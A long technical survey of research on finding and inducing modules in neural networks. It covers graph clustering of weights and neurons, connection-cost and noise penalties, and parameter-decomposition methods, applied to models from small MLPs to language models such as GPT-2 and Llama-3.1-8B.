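Most feed-forward neurons in a language model are inactive on any given input. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, used this to convert ordinary transformers into mixture-of-experts models. They split the neurons of each feed-forward layer into groups called experts and built a router for each layer to select which experts to use. The converted models used 10 to 30 per cent of the feed-forward parameters on each input and kept over 95 per cent of their original performance on various language tasks. With 25 per cent of the parameters, they ran about twice as fast.

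How much this implies about the groups depends on how well random groups would perform. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons in 96 groups of 32, and 5 per cent of the neurons are active on any input. If the groups are random, the quarter of the groups with the most active neurons on an input contains only about half of the active neurons. A method that loses little performance when it uses only a quarter of the layer has therefore probably grouped neurons that are active together, unless a few neurons matter far more than the rest. But neurons that are active together need not do a separate job, as the lesion tests on attention heads showed.

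Researchers later combined this grouping with selective pruning in an image transformer and in the language model Mistral 7B. They found task-specific groups of neurons, and the overlap between related tasks varied. The experts matched these neurons better in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

They also ran the analysis on randomly initialized models and found some of the same patterns in which neurons mattered for which task. A random network can produce such patterns because different tasks have different inputs. Texts about programming contain different tokens from texts about history, and a neuron with random weights will respond more strongly to some tokens than to others. Finding neurons that matter more for one task is therefore weak evidence of a learned module unless the effect is clearly larger than in an untrained model.

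### A weight graph for a whole transformer

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found a way to build one graph for a whole model from its weights. Instead of making the numbers in the stream into nodes, Wang connects the heads and neurons directly, and weights each edge by how well the directions that one component writes match those that a later one reads. If W is the matrix with which the first component writes and R the matrix with which the second reads, the coupling is

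‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons, this is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction written and the direction read. It is 0 for the earlier pair in which one neuron adds equal amounts to two numbers and the other responds to their difference. Rotating the stream changes R and W but not their product, so the coupling doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

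If the directions were random, the squared coupling would average 1/768 in GPT-2 small. Untrained models match this baseline, but about 47 per cent of head pairs in the trained model are clearly above it. Giving each of these pairs an edge would include nearly half of all possible edges, so Wang used a stricter test that kept only pairs with unusually strong coupling compared with other trained pairs of the same type and the same distance between layers. One head can influence another in three ways, by changing what it searches for, what it finds a match in, or what it copies. This gives 28,512 possible edges among the 144 heads, of which 1,051 passed the test.

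The Louvain method divided this graph into five communities with a Q of 0.283, and ten runs gave stable results. This Q is only slightly above what the 1/√d rule predicts for a random graph this dense. The random graphs in the first section averaged four edges per node and reached a Q of about 0.5. Wang's graph has 1,051 edges, an average of up to 14.6 per head, and at that density the rule lowers the random Q to about 0.26. The composition of the communities is more informative. Each spans at least eight of the 12 layers, so they are not just groups of neighbouring layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

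Wang tested this community by fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values. The model received a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy, and Wang measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Fixing the heads removed 94.7 per cent of this improvement, while fixing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9 per cent. Much of this difference comes from the five induction heads, which a random set would rarely include. They alone accounted for 60.8 per cent, so the rest of the community evidently matters too. The result held in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

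This is much stronger evidence of function than C or Q provides, since the community came from the weights alone. But Wang lesioned only this one of the five communities, because its function was already known, so the experiment does not show that the five have separate functions.

The map also covers neurons. The largest model Wang mapped is Pythia-6.9B. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 pairs of neurons have a coupling of at least 0.2, compared with 14 expected by chance. That is still only about one pair in 4,400, so a clustering method that sums over all the weights could easily miss these strong connections.

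### Communities in larger language models

Community detection can produce unstable partitions on language models, as on any other graph. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) addresses this for a network of a language model's modules by running the Louvain method 100 times, recording how often each pair of nodes ends up in the same community, and grouping nodes that are usually together. This removes the effect of the algorithm's random choices, but it does not show whether a graph built from other data would have the same communities.

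The largest language model in these studies is Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues grouped its neurons by their joint effect on predictions rather than by their weights. Other researchers use learned features instead of neurons, and a later section covers this work.

Their version of the Leiden algorithm also avoids the resolution limit of Q. It merges two groups only if the average edge weight between them exceeds a fixed value, γ, that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. In the ring of five-node groups from the first section, each pair of neighbouring groups has one of 25 possible links, so the average edge weight between them is 0.04. Any γ above 0.04 keeps the groups separate, however long the ring is.

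The search produced thousands of groups, many of them with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. A language model sorted those that passed the causal tests by what they appeared to do:

| Apparent function | Share of groups | Share of explained texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
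| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Most of the groups do small jobs, such as making the word "each" more likely where "each other" is about to occur, and are nowhere near the scale of a chip module such as a multiplier or a memory controller. A few do more, including a group of 42 neurons involved in multiplication in explicit arithmetic problems, prime factorizations and conversions from kilometres to miles. This reuse is notable because the small networks that Csordás and colleagues studied learned the same addition twice when its inputs arrived in different places.

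The groups also differ in how much they depend on individual neurons. The "an" group in the previous section still works without any one of its neurons, but a group that copies names from earlier in the text depends on a single neuron, and removing it changes the model's predictions drastically. A cluster can therefore contain several near-copies, or one essential neuron and others that support it.

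These groups account for only part of the model's behaviour. The 10.3 per cent of texts mentioned earlier includes every text for which a group passed the causal tests in at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7 per cent if the same group must pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3 per cent if it must pass in at least twelve. When groups are limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, the share is 6.7 per cent.

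The remaining texts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, but the method could also have missed small groups. It considers only the last token of each text, so it cannot find a group whose neurons work on different tokens, such as a neuron that reads the numbers in a sum and another that adds them. Each partition also assigns every neuron to a single group. If a neuron takes part in several computations, the algorithm has to separate it from some of the neurons it works with.

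## Inducing modules with penalties, connection costs and noise

If a clustering algorithm finds only weak clusters in an ordinary network, the network may have little structure, or the algorithm may miss structure that is there. To tell these apart, researchers can train a network in a way that should produce modules, on a task whose parts they know, and check whether partitioning recovers those parts. Golechha and colleagues specified before training which neurons belonged together. Most of the methods below don't specify the groups and only make training favor separation over mixing.

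### Penalizing eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues wanted to train networks to have a low n-cut. But an n-cut depends on a partition that can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, so they penalized eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, which change smoothly with the weights.

The second eigenvalue, λ₂, is a lower bound on the n-cut of any two-way division, but this alone does not justify the penalty, since a network could have a low bound and a high n-cut. The Cheeger inequality closes the gap. For a division into two parts, take the weight that crosses the boundary and divide it by the volume of the smaller part. The Cheeger constant, h, is the lowest value that any division achieves, and

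λ₂/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ₂)

If training pushes λ₂ towards zero, h also approaches zero, so a good division must exist. The bound is loose, though. In the two-stream network from the first section, λ₂ is 0.18 and h is 0.09, but the inequality only guarantees that h is at most 0.60. A later theorem extends the result to the k-th eigenvalue and k clusters.

The effect on a single weight follows from the eigenvector f. When the edge between neurons i and j gets stronger, the eigenvalue λ changes in proportion to

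(fᵢ − fⱼ)² − λ(fᵢ² + fⱼ²)

In the two-stream network, f is +1 on one stream and −1 on the other. The expression is 3.64 for an edge between the streams and −0.36 for an edge within a stream. The penalty therefore weakens edges between the streams about ten times as strongly as it strengthens edges within them.

The rescaling described earlier could also lower a ReLU network's eigenvalues. Filan and colleagues prevented this by first rescaling every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias had a fixed overall size.

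They tested the penalty on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. Each row of the table shows the average over ten networks.

| Penalty | Pruned | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
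| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the penalty reduced the share of weight that crosses cluster boundaries from about 59 to 46 per cent. The n-cut fell by 1.60 in these networks and by 1.12 in their shuffled copies, so about 70 per cent of the improvement comes from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement. Filan and colleagues write that little accuracy is lost, but the penalty raised the error rate of the pruned networks from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent.

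Without pruning, the penalized networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies, although they had been trained to be clusterable. Weight concentrated on a few neurons could explain this, as it probably does for networks trained with an L1 penalty. The penalty also doesn't match the measure, because low second, third and fourth eigenvalues favour a division into at most four clusters, while the n-cuts in the table are for 12 clusters.

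### Starting from clusters

Filan and colleagues' other method is simpler and worked better. Before training, they randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied every weight between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and every weight between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About one pair in ten shares a tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1). They then trained the network as usual.

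On full-size MNIST images, pruned networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 after ordinary initialization, and test accuracy hardly changed (98.3 per cent against 98.4). Shuffled copies of the pruned networks scored 9.20, almost the same as shuffled copies of ordinary networks, so the whole improvement here comes from where the weights are. The crossing share fell from 74 to 48 per cent, a far larger effect than dropout had.

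The result shows that training can preserve a division present at the start, but not that the division suits the task, because the tags were random. The tags would also have been a good test for the clustering algorithm, since they record which neurons were meant to belong together, but the published results include only n-cuts and accuracies, not a comparison of the clusters with the tags.

Clusterable initialization did little in convolutional networks. Small ones trained on MNIST had an n-cut of 10.15 after pruning, slightly worse than the 10.00 of their shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues used a milder setting for these networks, multiplying same-tag weights by 2.8 and different-tag weights by 0.8. A same-tag weight therefore started 3.5 times as strong as a comparable different-tag weight, compared with 7.7 times in the fully connected networks. This may explain part of the difference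 in results between the two kinds of network.

### Charging for long connections

In a brain, a long connection takes up space and energy, which favours groups of neighbouring neurons that work together. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, built this cost into training. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position. The neurons of a layer sit at equal intervals along a line, and neighbouring layers lie a distance y₀ apart. Training minimizes

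prediction error + λ (Σ d|w| + Σ y₀|b|)

where the sums run over all weights w and all biases b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The length d of a connection is

d = A × (sideways distance) + y₀

with the sideways distance measured as a fraction of the layer's width. If A is 0, all connections are equally long and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty. In the experiments on mathematical formulas, A was 2 and y₀ was 0.1. A connection straight ahead then has length 0.1, while one that also crosses half the layer has length 1.1 and costs eleven times as much for the same weight.

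Gradient descent can get stuck with this penalty. If two neurons that depend on each other start at opposite ends of their layers, weakening their connection makes the predictions worse, and no small change to the weights can bring them together. Every 200 steps, the method therefore picks the neurons with the largest total weight in each layer and swaps each one with the neuron in the same layer that reduces the total cost most, if any swap helps. Neurons keep their weights when they move, so the network's output stays the same. The procedure resembles the swaps in the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, and its aim is similar to that of chip placement, which tries to keep wires short.

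One of the tasks was to compute two formulas from four inputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The two outputs have no inputs in common. After training, the network consisted of two parallel groups of neurons, one leading from x₂ and x₄ to y₁ and the other from x₁ and x₃ to y₂. The test error rose modestly, from 0.0058 to 0.0074. Liu and colleagues judged the modules by eye, from a drawing in which thicker lines stand for larger weights, and did not run a partitioning algorithm on this network. Almost no weight connects the two groups, so the n-cut of this division would be close to 0 and an algorithm should find it easily.

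A second pair of formulas, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃, is a harder case because both outputs need all four inputs. A network can still compute the two products separately and combine them at the end. The trained network again had two parallel modules, presumably one for each product. With an L1 penalty alone, the network was sparse but showed no modules, and its error was higher.

Separate groups did not always have separate functions. A network that learned to add two numbers modulo 59 developed three groups, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but it seems more likely that each group supplies part of the evidence for every answer, because losing one of three reliable voters should do little harm to a majority decision. The details of the structure were also sensitive to the starting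 weights. Random changes of about one millionth left the groups mostly in the same positions but led to quite different connections from the second layer to the output.

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) added a statistical test. They trained recurrent networks with 400 hidden neurons on a square grid to do 20 simple cognitive tasks built from a shared set of subtasks. They then grouped the neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. To test whether neurons in the same group lay close together, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times for comparison. Only the networks with a distance cost had groups significantly more compact than the shuffled versions.

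The test shows that neurons with similar functions ended up near each other, but it is not a fair comparison with ordinary networks. Without a distance penalty, a neuron's position on the grid has no effect, so an ordinary network could not pass even if its neurons formed perfectly separate groups. Partitioning the weight graph would be a better comparison because it ignores positions.

Results are similar when neuron positions are learned. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) reports that modularity rose steadily with regularization strength in networks with a distance cost. In networks without one, modularity seemed to peak at weaker regularization.

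### Finding the modules of a navigating agent

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, by Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, combined a connection cost with an algorithm for finding the resulting modules. Their networks controlled an agent that moved through a small grid to reach a goal. In one task the agent had to choose the correct one of two keys, and in the others it had to avoid moving obstacles in two or three dimensions. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, received the coordinates of objects relative to the agent, and chose the direction of the agent's next step.

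The penalty on each weight w was log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1), where d is 1 for a connection straight ahead and about 1.41 for the longest one. The logarithm favours a few strong weights over many weak ones. At the same distance, an L1 penalty is the same for two weights of size 1 as for one of size 2, while the logarithmic penalty is lower for the single weight. Neurons could swap positions, as in brain-inspired modular training. After most of the training, the researchers pruned the smallest weights and continued training without the penalty.

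The Louvain method divided these networks into clusters that spanned too few layers, partly because cutting a long module into shorter pieces can raise Q. Suppose a network has two unconnected streams, each with three layers of weights. If all three layers carry the same total weight, the two streams have a Q of 0.50, and cutting each stream across the middle lowers Q to 0.42. But if the middle layer carries half as much weight as the others, the same cut raises Q from 0.50 to 0.55, so the algorithm would return four clusters instead of two.

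The inputs cause a different problem, because an input that feeds many neurons forms a dense patch with them. Louvain can make this patch its own cluster, which spans only one layer of weights and mixes neurons from several modules.

Soligo and colleagues changed the procedure in three steps:

1. Leave out the inputs and run Louvain on the remaining neurons. Then add each input to the cluster with which it has the strongest connections.
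2. Build a second graph from the correlations between the neurons' activations, and partition it in the same way.
3. Merge neighbouring clusters of the weight graph, one pair at a time, as long as a merger raises the sum of two scores. One score is isolation, the average share of a cluster's weight that stays inside it. The other is the adjusted Rand index, which compares the clusters with those from activations and is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

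Isolation alone would be a poor guide, because merging two clusters usually raises it. The comparison with activations discourages merging groups that behave differently. The table shows averages over the three tasks, with ten networks per task.

| Strength of penalty | Isolation, Louvain | Isolation, revised method | Match with activations, Louvain | Match with activations, revised method |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
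| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The revised method was bound to do better on these two scores, since it merges clusters to raise them. The match with activations also improved much more as the penalty got stronger, which is more informative because it suggests that the weights and the neurons' activity increasingly divided in the same way.

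To find out what the modules did, Soligo and colleagues disabled them one at a time by setting all their parameters to −50, and recorded 10,000 runs. One network from the three-dimensional task had three modules in its partition. The table shows how often the agent moved along each axis.

| Module disabled | Up or down | Left or right | Forward or backward | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
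| None | 21% | 43% | 36% | 77% |
| Module 0 | 41% | 53% | 6% | 40% |
| Module 1 | 23% | 6% | 71% | 45% |
| Module 2 | 6% | 23% | 71% | 53% |

Each module mainly affected one axis, the kind of double dissociation that the subclusters of image classifiers lacked. Reversing the sign of a module's parameters did more damage than disabling it, reducing the success rate to between 9 and 39 per cent. The division was less clean in a network with a weaker penalty. Disabling one module nearly eliminated vertical moves, but disabling the other only reduced horizontal moves from 50 to 28 per cent.

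The intervention is less independent of the partition than it seems, because each module includes the outputs for its own moves. Large negative parameters probably suppress those outputs whatever the hidden neurons compute, so the test is better evidence of which outputs belong to a module than of how the module makes decisions. Soligo and colleagues also point out that the remaining modules did not cause more failures per move, but an agent that cannot reach its goal keeps moving for longer, which by itself lowers the number of failures per move.

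At the penalty strength where modules appeared, the success rate fell by 11 to 13 per cent in the obstacle tasks but by less than 1 per cent in the key task. The networks had also lost about 90 per cent or more of their parameters. Very strong penalties produced isolated pathways even without a distance cost, so sparsity accounts for some of the separation. By contrast, a network trained on the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along one axis, developed only one visible module.

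### Noise that grows with activity

Distance costs require neurons to have positions. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, by Qian, Liang and Fiete, achieved separation without them, by making the neurons unreliable. The task was to learn four random non-linear functions at once, each with its own input and output, so that output 1 depends only on input 1, and so on. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. During training, each neuron's activation h received random noise with variance

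σ² |h|^α

With α = 0, the noise has the same variance at all levels of activation. With α = 1, its variance is proportional to the activation, as in the Poisson process that roughly describes the firing of many biological neurons. With α = 2, its standard deviation is proportional to the activation.

An ordinary network can solve this task while mixing the inputs, as long as later layers cancel the unwanted parts. If noise grows with activity, the neurons that carry the unwanted parts become noisier and the cancellation is no longer exact. Keeping the inputs apart avoids this error. Constant noise doesn't favor separation, because an unwanted signal doesn't increase it. Qian and colleagues show that for a network with one hidden layer, constant noise is equivalent to an L2 penalty, which is equally large whether the inputs are mixed or separate.

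To look for modules, they compared the incoming weights of the neurons in each layer and joined neurons with similar weights. The Laplacian of a graph with four separate groups has exactly four eigenvalues of 0. They therefore sorted the eigenvalues and inferred the number of modules from the position of the largest gap between consecutive values, rather than choosing the number themselves. The gap came after the fourth eigenvalue with α = 1 or 2, but there was no clear division into four with constant noise.

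Too much noise harms predictions, so Qian and colleagues also derived a penalty that imitates it:

Σ Wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer. An active neuron with strong outgoing weights costs the most. This penalty also produced four modules in networks with a variant of ReLU, but worked less well with tanh and sigmoid functions, which level off at high inputs.

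The most demanding test changed where the parts of the task had to interact, and the clusters matched both the parts and the stage at which they interacted. When the task combined inputs 2 and 3 before applying the four functions, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When the task instead combined the outputs of functions 2 and 3 at the end, the network kept four modules until the last layer and mixed the two signals only there.

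Dropout had a similar effect on the original task. At a dropout rate of p, it amounts to adding noise with a variance of about p·h², which corresponds to α = 2. This suggests another reason, besides near-copies of neurons, why dropout makes image classifiers more clusterable. But the mechanism may matter less there, because the classes of an image dataset are not completely independent, as the four functions are.

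The number of training examples needed before modules appeared grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. To separate the functions, the network has to learn that changing one input leaves the other outputs unchanged, which requires examples that lie close together. Filling the input space this densely takes more examples as the number of inputs grows. The penalty biases training toward modular solutions but provides no advance information about the task's structure.

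When trained on enough examples, networks with the new penalty performed better under noise during testing than networks with an L2 penalty, and this advantage appeared together with the modules. The modules may not have caused it, since the penalty was designed to reduce errors from this kind of noise.

Qian and colleagues tested generalization in different networks, which they built with separate pathways from the start. They trained these on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only examples in which both inputs had the same sign. The modular networks usually predicted the rest of the function as well as the part they had seen, while fully connected ones did much worse. In two or three of 20 runs, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training examples equally well. The experiment shows that an architecture suited to the task improves generalization, but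 it does not test whether modules that emerge through noise bring the same benefit.

### How independent were the answers?

The formulas in the experiments of Liu and Qian and their colleagues provide the best check on a partition, because they determine which outputs depend on which inputs before training begins. The axes of movement are a weaker standard. They divide navigation naturally, but an agent could also solve the task in other ways, for instance with one module for approaching the goal and another for avoiding obstacles. The penalty on eigenvalues was tested on digit recognition, where there was no known answer to check against because nobody knows what the parts of the task should be.

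Image classes can serve as a partial substitute. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* divided a layer into four blocks and measured how much information the most active block gave about an image's class, with a maximum possible value of 1.39. On 100 ImageNet classes, the value was 0.04 in ordinary networks and 0.05 in networks trained with the clusterability penalty of Golechha and colleagues. The paper's own method reached 0.65. This method leaves only the most active block on for each image, and rewards the network for choosing clearly and for using all the blocks equally often. Classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same block about three times as often as chance predicts, although the method chose blocks without using the labels.

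Lesion tests gave a less clear ranking. The researchers switched off each block and compared how much accuracy fell on the classes that mainly used it and on other classes. In one layer, the difference was 11 percentage points for the new method, 22 for the clusterability penalty and 11 for ordinary networks. In the next layer, it was 18, 14 and 7. Networks trained for clusterability therefore had blocks that mattered more for some classes, but most classes mainly used the same one or two blocks. The clusterability penalty reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset of smaller images, so these results give little support to the study's argument that enforcing clusterability damages accuracy.

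A shortage of neurons and weights may help explain why the navigation networks specialized more clearly. Béna and Goodman found in 2025 that when both halves of a network received both digits, specialization depended mainly on the size of the halves and appeared when a half had too few neurons to recognize both digits. A connection cost followed by pruning also leaves few spare neurons and weights.

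The clearest successes came on tasks whose parts had their own inputs, their own outputs or both. Csordás and colleagues found that ordinary networks already use largely separate weights on such tasks, even when both parts require the same operation. Their task of adding or multiplying, in which the two operations share inputs and outputs, would be a harder test.

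## Replacing neurons with other nodes in the graph

A weight graph can misrepresent even a network with clearly separate parts, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. The two-stream network from the first section has weights of 1 within each stream and 0.1 between them, and its n-cut is 0.18. Suppose its hidden neurons use ReLU. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of the first stream's hidden neuron by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this change, so the network's outputs stay the same.

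The first stream's input now has an edge of weight 10 to the hidden neuron, while the first stream's output has an edge of only 0.1 to it, which is no stronger than that output's edge to the other stream. The n-cut of the two streams rises to 0.29, and they are no longer the best partition, because moving the first stream's output into the other cluster gives an n-cut of 0.28. An algorithm that minimized n-cut perfectly would therefore return the wrong parts.

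To stop training from lowering their eigenvalue penalty in this way, Filan and colleagues rescaled the network after every training step. They multiplied each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by the factor that gave them a combined Euclidean norm of √2, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. The value √2 suits a common method of initializing weights in ReLU networks.

Under this rule, the original and rescaled two-stream networks have the same graph, with an n-cut of 0.18. The rule also removes the false clusters from the earlier example with four identical hidden neurons. Filan and colleagues describe applying the rule only in the penalty, not when measuring ordinary networks. The rule also doesn't address the deeper problem that neurons may be the wrong nodes.

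### Features that share neurons

Researchers call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, as described earlier. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, study it in a small model that squeezes five inputs through a hidden layer of two neurons and tries to reproduce them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each input has a column in the matrix W that contains its weights to the two hidden neurons. If few inputs are active at once during training, the five columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. With columns of length 1, an active input contributes 1 to its own output, 0.31 to two of the others and −0.81 to the remaining two. A negative bias and the ReLU can suppress most of the unwanted values.

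The model therefore does five separate jobs, and both hidden neurons take part in nearly all of them. A partition puts each hidden neuron in only one cluster, so at most two clusters can contain a hidden neuron. Real modules can share neurons in this way, and when they do, no partition of the neurons can separate them.

Logic gates don't have these problems. Their signals are 0 or 1, so nobody can rescale them, and a gate's type determines what it computes. A gate can serve several modules, like the shared test for zero mentioned earlier, but it computes the same thing for all of them. A neuron in superposition contributes to different features on different inputs, and you can't tell from its activation alone which feature is present.

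### The Local Interaction Basis

A milder possibility is that a network has no more features than neurons, but that each feature lies along a combination of neurons. A change of coordinates would then be enough to reveal the features. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested this idea with a method that builds a new graph in three steps:

1. Record each layer's activations on many inputs and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the neurons with uncorrelated directions. Drop directions that hardly vary, and rescale the others to have the same variance.
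2. Work backwards from the last layer. In each layer, measure how small changes in the activations affect the features of the next layer, and rotate the directions to line up with the strongest effects. Drop directions with almost no effect, and scale the rest by the size of their effect.
3. Make each remaining direction a node, and join features in neighbouring layers by edges that measure how much one contributes to the other.

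The first two steps cancel the rescaling of a ReLU neuron. The new directions start with equal variance and get their final size from their effect on the next layer, whatever the neuron's original scale.

For a single input x, the contribution of feature j to feature i in the next layer is

Aᵢⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) ∫₀¹ (∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ) dα, evaluated at z = αf(x)

where fⱼ(x) is the value of feature j and F is the function that computes the next layer's features. The formula raises all of a layer's features together from zero to their actual values, and adds up the share of the change in feature i that comes from feature j. In a linear layer, this is simply the weight multiplied by the feature's value. The edge strength E is the root mean square of these contributions over all inputs, so positive and negative contributions do not cancel.

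To look for modules, Bushnaq and colleagues first removed as many of the weakest edges as they could without losing much accuracy. They gave each remaining edge of strength E a weight of log(E/ε), where ε is the strength of the weakest edge they had to keep, and used the Leiden algorithm to search for a partition with a high Q. They would have preferred to count how many nodes they would have to remove to disconnect two modules, but this takes too long to compute. The logarithm approximates this count by making the number of edges matter more than their strength, so an edge 100 times as strong as ε counts only twice as much as one 10 times as strong as ε.

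### Results on small networks and language models

The most informative test was addition modulo 113. Transformers do this task using waves of several frequencies. Features with different frequencies should hardly interact, so good clusters should match the frequencies.

In the clearest case they mostly did, separating the three most important frequencies. But this was the simplest of five trained models, and Bushnaq and colleagues had tuned the resolution parameter γ for it, to 0.5 from the default of 1. The modules in the other models were less clear, and the researchers conclude that their clustering does not work reliably.

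The new directions were not clearly better than those from PCA alone either. Bushnaq and colleagues examined 150 directions, the ten most important in each of three layers of the five models. A single frequency explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in 74 of these directions, compared with 68 of those from PCA, and one model accounts for the whole difference.

The method did better on small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. In every layer of all five networks, it needed fewer edges than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In the network examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of neighbouring layers were enough, although 3,600 edges were possible between the two hidden layers.

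Bushnaq and colleagues followed a path of especially strong edges and found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. When they set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. Some improvement was expected because the correction supplies information about the right answer, but the gain shows that the network uses the direction for this distinction. PCA spread the distinction over several directions. But the researchers noticed the path by eye, so it is not evidence that the clustering algorithm can find functional modules.

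On the language models GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, the method offered no substantial gain. In GPT-2 small, 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions in the attention and feed-forward layers could be removed using either the new directions or those from PCA, but with a fairly large loss in prediction quality. Between two layers with 768 features each, removing 95 per cent of the possible edges would still leave about 29,000. Apart from four that tracked a token's position in the text, the features were hard to interpret, and the graphs showed no evidence of modules.

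Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that, contrary to their assumption, language models represent more features than they have dimensions. The negative result is only weak evidence that language models lack modules, because the clustering was unreliable even on modular addition.

### Splitting the weights into overlapping parts

Parameter decomposition allows for superposition by dividing the weights instead of the neurons. It writes the network's full set of weights as a sum of components, each with the same shape as the original. For example, a weight of 0.8 can be the sum of 0.5 in one component and 0.3 in another. Two components can therefore share a neuron or even a single weight, which a partition of the neurons does not allow.

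Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains components to add up to the network's original weights. As few components as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for an input, then runs the network with only those components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

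In the model with five inputs and two hidden neurons, the expected components are the five columns of W, since the network uses a column only when its input is active. Standard matrix decompositions cannot find them, because they return at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a method that needs less compute and is easier to tune. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form uvᵀ. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each subcomponent as reading the incoming activity along the direction v and writing the result along the direction u. A small network learns to predict how necessary each subcomponent is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output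 to stay the same. This tests many combinations of removals, because two subcomponents that cancel each other can seem unnecessary if they are always removed together.

The table compares the recovered columns with the true ones. A direction match of 1 means the recovered and true columns point the same way, and a size ratio of 1 means they have the same length.

| Test model | Direction match, attribution-based | Direction match, stochastic | Size ratio, attribution-based | Size ratio, stochastic |
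|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden neurons | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the right directions, but the attribution-based components were too small.

A harder test model has only 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. In the weights that lead into the neurons, both methods found one component per function, each spread over several neurons. A few of the components found by the attribution-based method also partly computed a second function. Both methods also recovered the functions when the neurons were spread over two layers. The stochastic method also recovered them with three layers, but its results on the multi-layer models depended somewhat on the random starting point.

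The methods gave different results for the weights that lead out of the neurons. The attribution-based method divided them into about 100 parts, while the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were always active together and so formed a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the earlier division was an error caused by a poorly chosen setting. But they write that they were originally unsure of the correct answer, so this half of the model is a weaker test of recovery than the half that leads into the neurons.

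### From toy models to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In addition to using random removals, they searched for the combinations of removals that did the most damage. The decomposition had about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

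Nobody knows the true parts of this model, so the evidence is less direct. With only the necessary subcomponents switched on for each token, the prediction loss was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training. A long enough search could still find ways to ruin the output by removing supposedly unnecessary subcomponents.

The subcomponents also varied between runs. On average, the cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents but well below 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. This variation adds a source of instability to partitioning, because the nodes can differ between runs before any clustering begins.

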